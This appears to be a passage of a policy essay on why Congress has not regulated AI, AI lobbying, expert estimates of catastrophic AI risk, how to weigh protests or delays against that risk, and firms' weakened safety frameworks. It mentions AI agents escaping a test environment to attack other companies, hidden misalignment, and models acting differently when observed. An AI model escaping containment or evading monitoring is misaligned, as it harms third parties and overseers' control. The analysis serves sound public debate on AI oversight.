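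On September 16, 2026, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their advanced models. He sought unanimous consent, which skips debate but fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He instead offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

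Paul had considered the bill and gave a reason for opposing it, but the other 99 senators never had to state a position. Kennedy used this route because he thought it was the only one open. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that passing an AI bill in the ordinary way "would be impossible" before the midterms.

### How a popular bill fails

The House of Representatives can normally vote on a bill only if its leaders schedule it. Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) reported that Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who helps lead the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, thought several AI bills had enough support to pass and called the delay "very much a leadership issue". It also reported that Speaker Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Beyer has an interest in blaming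 the other party, and nobody can check his count without a vote. A majority of House members can also force a vote by signing a discharge petition, but that takes weeks, and the September recess left them only days. It also means defying their own leaders, which members seldom do for an issue ranked eleventh in importance.

A bill can also fail even when most legislators want a law. Suppose 45 of 100 senators want federal AI rules only if states may go further, 35 want them only if they replace state laws, and 20 want none. Then 80 senators want federal rules, but no bill can get more than 45 votes, and most bills need 60 to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a vote by refusing to end debate.

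The dispute over the FRONTIER Act is similar, since some of the strongest supporters of its federal powers could not accept its override of state laws. Talks also stalled in September on a Senate bill that included an override.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes in American policy and found in 2014 that even those with the support of 80% of the public took effect within four years only about 43% of the time. The failure of a popular AI law is therefore weak evidence that the cause is peculiar to AI. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, made a similar point to the Associated Press when he asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing other things Congress had not done, such as passing a budget.

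### Money on both sides

AI firms spent modest sums on lobbying when Congress first took up AI. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta, which lobbies on many other matters, spent about $24 million in 2024. Spending grew much larger once the industry turned to elections. Two networks of political committees spent at least $117 million between them on the 2026 midterms. Most of these figures are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the fundraising totals are from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

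| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Donors include | Anthropic, which gave half the money, and Dario Amodei | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz |
| Raised before the election | $80 million | $125 million |
| Spent on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time of the count |

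Leading the Future had a success rate of about 85%, compared with 59% for Public First. The difference does not show which side's money did more, because many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and would have won without its help.

The best evidence of an attempt at capture is the campaign against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him in a Democratic primary in June, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Legislators elsewhere could conclude that writing an AI safety law would endanger their careers. The attack also lost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI's employees protested.

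It is hard to show that this money stopped a federal law. Congress had let AI bills lapse for years before either network spent much on elections. By September 2026 the heads of several leading firms were asking for rules and had not got any, so those firms do not control Congress. Some candidates took money from Leading the Future without adopting its views. It spent more than $2 million on advertising to support Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, yet he came out in favour of state AI rules.

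But when a bill must pass both chambers and escape a veto, its opponents need to win over only one person who can stop it, such as a committee chairman or the president. Technology billionaires have spent heavily to win President Trump's favour, which gives people reason to suspect capture but doesn't prove it. Trump also sees AI as vital to competition with other countries and to the stock market, as CityNews reported, and he could hold those views without any donation.

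### Europe's recorded decisions

Europe has debated and decided the same question in public. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 for an AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament asked for some. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that the makers of such models should regulate themselves under codes of conduct, which is close to what Speaker Johnson wants. But the Act that Parliament passed in March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, imposed binding duties on them, and the national governments approved it in May.

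The Digital Omnibus then postponed the Act's high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that firms needed were not ready. The postponement required a new law, agreed by Parliament and the national governments, which set new dates and also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. Europeans who dislike the delay can find out who supported it and when it will end. Industry lobbied hard for the delay, and money may have influenced it, but it was still a considered public decision.

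California has a similar record. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he published his reasons and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later, he signed a narrower law that drew on their work. Congress has no such record on catastrophic AI risk.

### The most likely reading before November 2026

The best argument that Congress made a considered decision not to legislate begins with the 2024 election. The Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation. Voters elected Trump, who repealed the order on his first day in office. He, Johnson and Vice President Vance have since publicly defended light regulation and given reasons for it. The White House's refusal to require more of AI firms is therefore a considered decision by elected officials.

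Congress and the public did not necessarily make the same decision. A promise to repeal one order is not a position on what to do if AI escapes human control, and hardly anyone chose a president in 2024 on that question. Two years later, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Republicans in Congress were not united behind him either, since Thune, Hawley, Kennedy and Cruz were all working on their own bills.

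The evidence suggests that Congress neglected the issue in the early years and was deadlocked in the summer and autumn of 2026. Even in the early years, it did not ignore AI entirely. A Senate group led by Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, studied AI and recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion on it over three years, partly on safeguards, but little followed. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, ignorance could no longer plausibly explain most members' inaction. By then Congress could not agree on the many proposals before it, and its leaders would not schedule votes. Capture may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it decided the outcome.

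A deadlock in Congress determines what the law is, but it does not show what people think, because the existing law stays in place until enough people agree to change it. Defenders of Congress can argue that deadlock is also a democratic result, since Americans chose a system in which laws are hard to pass. But the filibuster, which is part of what makes them hard to pass, is not mentioned in the Constitution.

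If deadlock explains the missing laws, it justifies breaking the law less than people who do so might hope, because legislators who were working on bills could still respond to lawful pressure.

### The midterms and the Congress of January 2027

Democrats won at least 259 House seats on November 3, against 173 for Republicans, and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues think voters appear to have given legislators a mandate on AI policy in particular. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor.

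The mandate is real but narrower than those figures suggest, because voters could name as many major factors as they liked. CBS News (2026) reported that about nine in ten named government corruption as a major factor, and that when voters had to pick the single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were also angry about prices and the war with Iran. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

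Votes on data centres are also poor evidence of what people think about catastrophic risk. Someone can vote against a data centre because of her electricity bill and have no view on whether an AI model could escape its developer's control. The clearest public mandate is for some kind of action on AI, which leaves open whether Congress should require licences, require audits or impose a ban.

The new Congress will include members who know AI policy, such as Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate committee that has led work on AI, opposes a comprehensive override of state laws, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) says a broad override is unlikely. That could remove the bargain that helped defeat the 2026 bills, but new bills may also lose the support of Republicans who wanted the override.

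Even if all Democrats vote together, they will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Rivalries among Democrats are another obstacle. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own committees' powers, according to Lau and colleagues.

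What the new Congress does will change how people should interpret the lack of laws. If it holds hearings, brings a strong bill to the floor and votes it down for stated reasons, that will be a considered decision, and people who try to impose the same limits by other means will be overriding it. If it passes a weaker law than campaigners want, campaigners who seek stricter limits by other means will also be overriding its decision, at least on the points it debated. If most members vote for a bill and a filibuster or a veto stops it, the result will be another deadlock, but voters will know whom to hold responsible in 2028. If the leaders again let every bill die without a vote, they will not be able to blame a lack of warning or public interest.

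## How likely the catastrophe must be

If the new Congress debates strict limits on AI and votes them down, its members will have decided how much risk the country should accept, but they will not have changed the risk. In Premise 1 of the argument, that risk is "serious" but has no number attached. A firm deciding whether to delay a model, or a protester deciding whether to block a door, needs at least a rough number.

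### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) quantify the danger with a Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Experts in a Delphi study answer the same questions several times without knowing who the others are, and they read one another's answers and reasons between rounds. They can then correct misunderstandings without deferring to whoever is most famous.

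The panel had 272 members from 37 countries. Members needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI lab, a government agency or a think tank, or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. The researchers emailed people from their own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks and let anyone apply through a public form. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them.

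The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to September 2030. For each risk they knew about, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a world that adds no new safety measures and once for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. These were the average chances they gave to catastrophic harm from five of the risks:

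| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI that pursues unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With those measures, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

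The broad definition of "catastrophic" makes these figures much less alarming. The experts could apply the word to more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so a similar loss caused by AI would count. The 21.5% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of human extinction, or even of a million deaths. Adding the 24 figures together would also be a mistake, because one disaster could fall under several headings.

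Stricter definitions of catastrophe produce far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills about 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The best known of these, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, so its forecasters had not seen AI's progress since then. But some of them had good records of predicting world events, whereas the Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered. People who choose to study a danger, or to answer a survey about it, tend to be more worried than others.

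The panel also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for dealing with each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). For most risks, developers of general-purpose AI and governing bodies (governments, regulators and standards bodies) got a median score of 4 or 5. One expert wrote of the governing bodies that "it ultimately falls on them to protect the public." Members of the public got 2 or 3, although the experts thought them among the most vulnerable.

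This supports premise 2 only in part, since the panel ranked firms alongside the state rather than second to it. Each score also combined an actor's obligation, its ability to help and its part in causing the harm, so developers may have scored highly partly because they build the systems. The panel did not consider who should act if firms and governments both failed, which is the subject of premise 4.

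### Estimates from inside the firms

People at the AI firms often give higher figures than the tournament forecasters, but they are seldom estimating the same thing. Amodei's 25% covers any very bad outcome, which could include a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power, whereas Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is only for AI killing all humans within ten years. Altman gave 10% as an example of an unacceptable risk, not as an estimate. Elon Musk said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10% or 20%, while Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has put it below 0.01%.

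Insiders know what unreleased models can do and how well the safeguards work. But the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how governments, criminals and rival firms will behave over many years, and a machine learning researcher has no special knowledge of that. The firms' researchers are also self-selected. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, and those who worry most may refuse to work at any frontier developer. Financial interests could bias the estimates in either direction, since a high estimate advertises a powerful product and a low one discourages regulation.

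A broader survey, run by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, gives a figure between the extremes. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Most respondents did not work at frontier developers, so the worry extends beyond the people who sell the technology. But answers changed with the wording of the question, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate.

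### METR's reviews of Anthropic

These estimates are mostly about AI systems that nobody has built yet, and there is better evidence about existing models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether the company's own models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed, and very unlikely to have severe and pervasive hidden misalignment. It also argued that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The company rated the risk "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

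Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument for METR, the evaluation organisation. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. But they based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less on the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

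The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

If a model is safe because it is weak, we should not expect it to stay safe as it improves. METR's later work suggests that Anthropic's models are improving quickly. Their benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. By the end of October, Anthropic had finished training two models newer than those in its August report.

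Anthropic separately assesses the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was "very low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

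Outsiders cannot check all of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's authors found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR takes no payment from the firms for such work, but its staff disagreed about some of the findings, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. There is even less evidence about the other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but over only four weeks.

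A low risk today is compatible with the Delphi panel's figures. METR reviewed one company's models as they stood in July 2026, while the panel considered anything an AI system might do by September 2030. So a person can believe both that current models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that the next few years are dangerous.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think of AI as a normal technology, argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They described three ways to arrive at a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, but AI has not yet caused any extinctions. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike from physics and the record of smaller ones, but there is no comparable theory of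 AI. That leaves personal judgement, which can look like a measurement when it is stated as a percentage.

Judgement can still be good, as the best forecasters of elections and wars have shown, but their skill is hard to test on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The chance that none of the disasters happens is:

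If the first forecaster is right: 0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If the second is right: 0.999^100 ≈ 90%

A century without any of these disasters would therefore be only weak evidence for the second forecaster, even though their forecasts differ by a factor of ten. Human extinction could happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

Discussion doesn't reliably bring estimates together. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues asked 22 forecasters and AI experts to debate the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the risk at about 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, and after weeks of discussion neither had moved much towards the other. The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the most informative would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

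Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a related complaint about "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. It argues that people should examine the particular steps by which a catastrophe would happen, since these usually look more like familiar risks than the headline number suggests. Its writers have spent years disputing predictions of environmental collapse and disclaim any expertise in AI. They also accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware, and that governments need to account for this.

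The most practical reply is that an official who lets a firm release a model is treating the risk as small enough to accept, even if she never puts a number on it. If she has no good estimate, she can still ask whether a measure would be worthwhile at the lowest probability that informed people defend. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection would pass that test, and Narayanan and Kapoor support both.

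Researchers can also test for some of the steps towards a catastrophe, such as a model breaking out of a secure environment or behaving differently when it detects that it is being observed. These tests cannot produce a probability of extinction, but a run of bad results should raise anyone's estimate, and a run of good ones should lower it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the belief that frontier AI is safe is controversial too, and developers who act on it expose everyone else to the consequences if it is wrong. The principle therefore gives no reason to prefer the developers' guess to their critics'.

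The objection defeats arguments that need a precise figure. Nobody can show that the risk is 10% rather than 1%, so a measure that would be justified at 10% but not at 1% is poorly supported. But the objection does not show that anyone may treat the risk as zero.

### Weighing an act against the risk

The probability of a catastrophe is only one part of proportionality. The others are how many people the catastrophe would harm, how far an act would lower its probability, how much harm the act itself would do, and who would suffer that harm. The first three give the number of lives an act can be expected to save:

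people at risk × probability of catastrophe × share of that probability the act removes

To compare four acts, suppose that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, that future generations do not count, and that $10 million of cost is as bad as one death. Suppose also that each act removes the same share of the risk however large the risk is. The remaining assumptions are guesses, chosen to show how the method works:

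- Writing to a legislator takes an hour, worth $40. It has a 1 in 500 million chance of securing an AI law, in line with the earlier sum for one citizen's campaigning. The law would remove a fiftieth of the risk.
- A researcher who resigns loses $2 million in pay and shares. She has a 1 in 100,000 chance of prompting changes that remove a hundredth of the risk.
- A firm that delays a model by six months removes a hundredth of the risk. It loses $10 billion, and 20,000 patients die because treatments developed with AI arrive later.
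- A one-day blockade stops 1,000 people from doing work worth $1,000 each. It raises the chance of the same AI law by 1 in 2 million, after allowing for the chance that it turns legislators against the law.

For the firm's delay at a risk of 1%, the sum is 8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 800,000 lives. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Act | Harm done, in lives | Lives saved at 10% | Lives saved at 1% | Lives saved at 0.01% | Who bears the harm |
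|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to a legislator | 0.000004 | 0.032 | 0.0032 | 0.000032 | The writer |
| Resigning | 0.2 | 80 | 8 | 0.08 | The researcher |
| Delaying a model by six months | 21,000 | 8 million | 800,000 | 8,000 | Shareholders and patients |
| One-day blockade | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.008 | The firm and its staff |

If the probability of catastrophe is 10% or 1%, all four acts save more lives than they lose. If it is 0.01%, only the letter does. The result for the other three therefore depends on whether the probability is 1% or 0.01%, and not on whether it is 10% or 1%, the question that takes up much of the public debate.

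The guesses about what each act achieves matter at least as much. The blockade saves nobody on average if it is as likely to set back a good law as to help it, however high the risk. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the firm's delay may save nobody either.

The sum also leaves out the last column. A researcher may give up $2 million on weak evidence because the money is hers. But the patients in the third row have not agreed to die for a safer world, nor have the staff behind the blockaded door agreed to lose a day's work. The firm can answer that it is only withholding a product it never owed anyone, whereas the protesters are interfering with other people's lawful work. That difference is real, but the 20,000 deaths still matter, and the firm still needs better evidence than the researcher does.

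### Why the bare sum proves too much

A test that justifies every act when the risk of catastrophe is 1% is suspect. With 8 billion lives at stake and a 10% risk, an act that killed ten people would pass if it removed more than one part in 80 million of the risk. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so anyone who wants to justify the act can convince themselves that it passes. An executive who thinks AI will eventually save billions of people from disease can use the same calculation to excuse almost anything that makes that happen sooner.

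Philosophers call the underlying problem fanaticism. A fanatical theory lets a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh any ordinary benefit, however certain. Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) illustrates this with a mugger who asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal does not believe him. But however unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep his promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

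If the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 10%, worrying about it is not a case of Pascal's mugging, since people insure their houses against much less likely fires. But any individual act has only a tiny chance of preventing the catastrophe. On the assumptions above, the letter has a 1 in 250 billion chance of doing so even if the risk is 10%.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" that it is difficult to reject fanaticism altogether. Suppose an unlimited number of people need saving, and a rescuer is certain to save 1,000 of them. Someone offers her a 99.9% chance of saving 10,000 instead, which looks clearly better. She can keep making such swaps, each time multiplying the number saved by ten and her chance of success by 0.999. After 10,000 swaps, her chance of saving anyone is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If she takes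 every swap, she ends up a fanatic. If she stops somewhere, she must turn down a tenfold gain to avoid a trivial loss of probability, which also seems unreasonable.

Some philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022), conclude that accepting fanaticism is less bad than rejecting it. But even Wilkinson's argument is about what is best given the right probabilities. A person about to harm someone has only her own guesses at those probabilities, and the people she would harm may have better ones.

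### Four limits

Rights are the most familiar limit. On Robert Nozick's view, they are constraints on what people may do to one another, so a large total benefit does not by itself justify killing an innocent person. Many philosophers allow a right to be overridden when that would save enough lives. If "enough" meant an expected number, fanaticism would return, because even a small chance of saving 8 billion people is a large expected number. The exception therefore has to require strong evidence that the act will save those lives. Rights rule out violence but hardly restrict writing letters or resigning. A blockade falls in between because it restricts other people's movement, but only briefly.

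Another proposal is to ignore probabilities below some minimum. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which such men did not worry about. This rule would justify ignoring the mugger, but if each person applied it to her own act, it would also justify not writing the letter and not voting. A million people would then stay at home although together they could raise the chance of an AI law by ten percentage points. The minimum makes more sense when applied to the whole campaign, but a person can use the campaign's probability to justify her own act only if others are really taking part.

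Courts require imminence in necessity cases, and the same requirement could apply here. Forecasts for the next month are usually better than forecasts for the next decade, and they can be checked sooner. But imminence is a bad requirement for precautions that take years to prepare, such as training inspectors.

Finally, anyone who wants to impose burdens on others should have evidence that those others can check. A private conviction may be sincere and even correct, but the people who bear the burden cannot tell it from a delusion. The same requirement applies to firms. When Anthropic asks the public to accept that its models are safe, and redacts the evidence that METR found most informative, it is asking for trust on a matter that most people cannot examine. The company has a good reason to keep some of the material from competitors, but it could show that material to a public inspector.

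None of these limits works well alone. A minimum probability alone would permit killing whenever the probability was high enough, and rights alone would give no guidance on how much a firm should spend on safety. Together they explain why a duty to write letters does not become a permission to hurt people as more lives are at stake.

### How much evidence each act needs

A credible warning is enough to justify acts that burden others little. Thousands of researchers take the danger seriously and can explain how it might come about, which already justifies writing to a legislator, voting with AI in mind or testifying. It also justifies laws that make firms disclose what they know, since these would burden firms little and improve everyone's estimates. LeCun's estimate is not a good reason to reject these measures, because even at a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the letter in the table was worth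 spending an hour on.

A researcher who resigns needs only to have examined her evidence honestly and to think her work is too dangerous, since she bears most of the consequences. A firm needs stronger grounds to delay a model, because the delay also harms customers and patients. It should be able to point to a specific failure or an unanswered question about that model, and say what would settle it. Anthropic's policy once included commitments of this kind. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that a newer version drops the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about the risk. It also reports that Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

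Present evidence supports a delay of weeks or months for models more capable than the ones METR reviewed. The Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents can escape a test environment and attack other companies. METR's reviewers think that most of today's safety comes from limits on what models can do, and that those limits are disappearing quickly. A developer that cannot rule out misalignment in another way has a specific question to answer before it trains or uses a much stronger system. The same evidence supports a law that lets officials order such a delay, if the law requires them to give reasons and to lift the order once the developer has addressed them.

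It does not support acts that require a close and well-established catastrophe, such as shutting down a company by force or seriously harming anyone. No public evidence shows that a particular system is about to cause a disaster, and METR's best guess is that the most recent models it reviewed are not about to cause one. A brief nonviolent blockade requires less evidence of danger because it does little harm, but its organisers cannot make up for doubtful results by citing the 8 billion lives at risk. They need some reason to believe that the blockade would make a good law more likely.

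## Whether action without a law reduces the risk

A pledge, a resignation or a blockade is hard to justify if it does not reduce the risk, but its effect is hard to judge. A firm's good behaviour after a pledge proves little if the firm would have behaved that way without one. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe before and after a protest, so the evidence is limited to what firms did, what legislators passed and what the public came to think.

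### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release and to protect the files that contain a trained model. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average score for protecting model files was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

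A company may guard its models well and say little about how, so the lowest scores partly reflect secrecy. The highest scores don't show that the pledge worked, because OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before it signed the pledge.

The commitments that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 probably changed more. Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below its own limits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Nine other companies published their first frameworks after the summit, and some probably would not have done so without it.

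The frameworks themselves are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the highest score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so the novelty of AI explains only part of the shortfall. The scores cover what companies wrote, not what they did, but the wording matters because many companies wrote only that they "may consider" steps such as pausing, and nobody can show that a company has broken such a vague commitment.

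### How firms rewrote their frameworks

Companies can also change their frameworks whenever they like. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the important changes, the company's own account of the revision did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, it did not mention the general subject. Companies were more likely to leave a weakening unclear (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

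Companies differ widely in how they disclose changes to their frameworks. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with every revision since May 2025, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu's figures call for some caution, because an AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently. A weaker commitment doesn't always mean more danger, since a company may drop a test that is no longer useful. But anyone who relies on a framework to limit the risk should expect the next version to promise less.

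### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic never publicly invoked that clause. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, in line with the policy. But eight days earlier it had narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model's files.

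On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with a more flexible policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. The policy's appendix includes commitments that relate to competitors. A critic in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that employees had never said the original promise depended on what rivals did, and that the company could have included that condition from the start.

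The critic is right that the change was large. Kaplan may be right to worry about rivals, but the company could have foreseen that problem just as easily in 2023, when the promise helped its reputation. OpenAI had taken a similar step in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The restraint firms showed later in 2026 did not depend on the old promise. OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face. On September 28 it held back its Astra 6.1 model because internal tests found that it did not meet safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Anthropic announced its six-week training delay nine months after it gave up its promise to pause. These few cases suggest that incidents and public pressure influence firms more than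 their written promises do. The frameworks may still have helped indirectly, since a company must decide what to test for before it can find out that a model fails.

### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Each company agreed to take four steps:

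- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use
- set up an internal team to make sure these controls work
- have an independent external auditor assess them
- give an independent board committee the job of reading the reports and seeing that the company fixes any problems

According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the controls should also stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding." But it has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. Musk described the arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework," which he thought better than each grading only its own.

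The accord probably changed little at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives had promised outside evaluation 17 days earlier. It may have changed more at the other four companies, which had made no such promise that month. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but they will only "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, CNA reported.

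Neither deadline has passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies are keeping the agreement. Hiring an auditor would show only that they can meet an easy deadline. An auditor publishing an unwelcome finding, or a board committee delaying a profitable model, would be better evidence.

### Outside evaluators so far

Amodei's promise to give evaluators access like an employee's is easier to check. Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings,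 but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

Anthropic has kept most of its promise with one evaluator but much less of it with the others. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, is reviewing only one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

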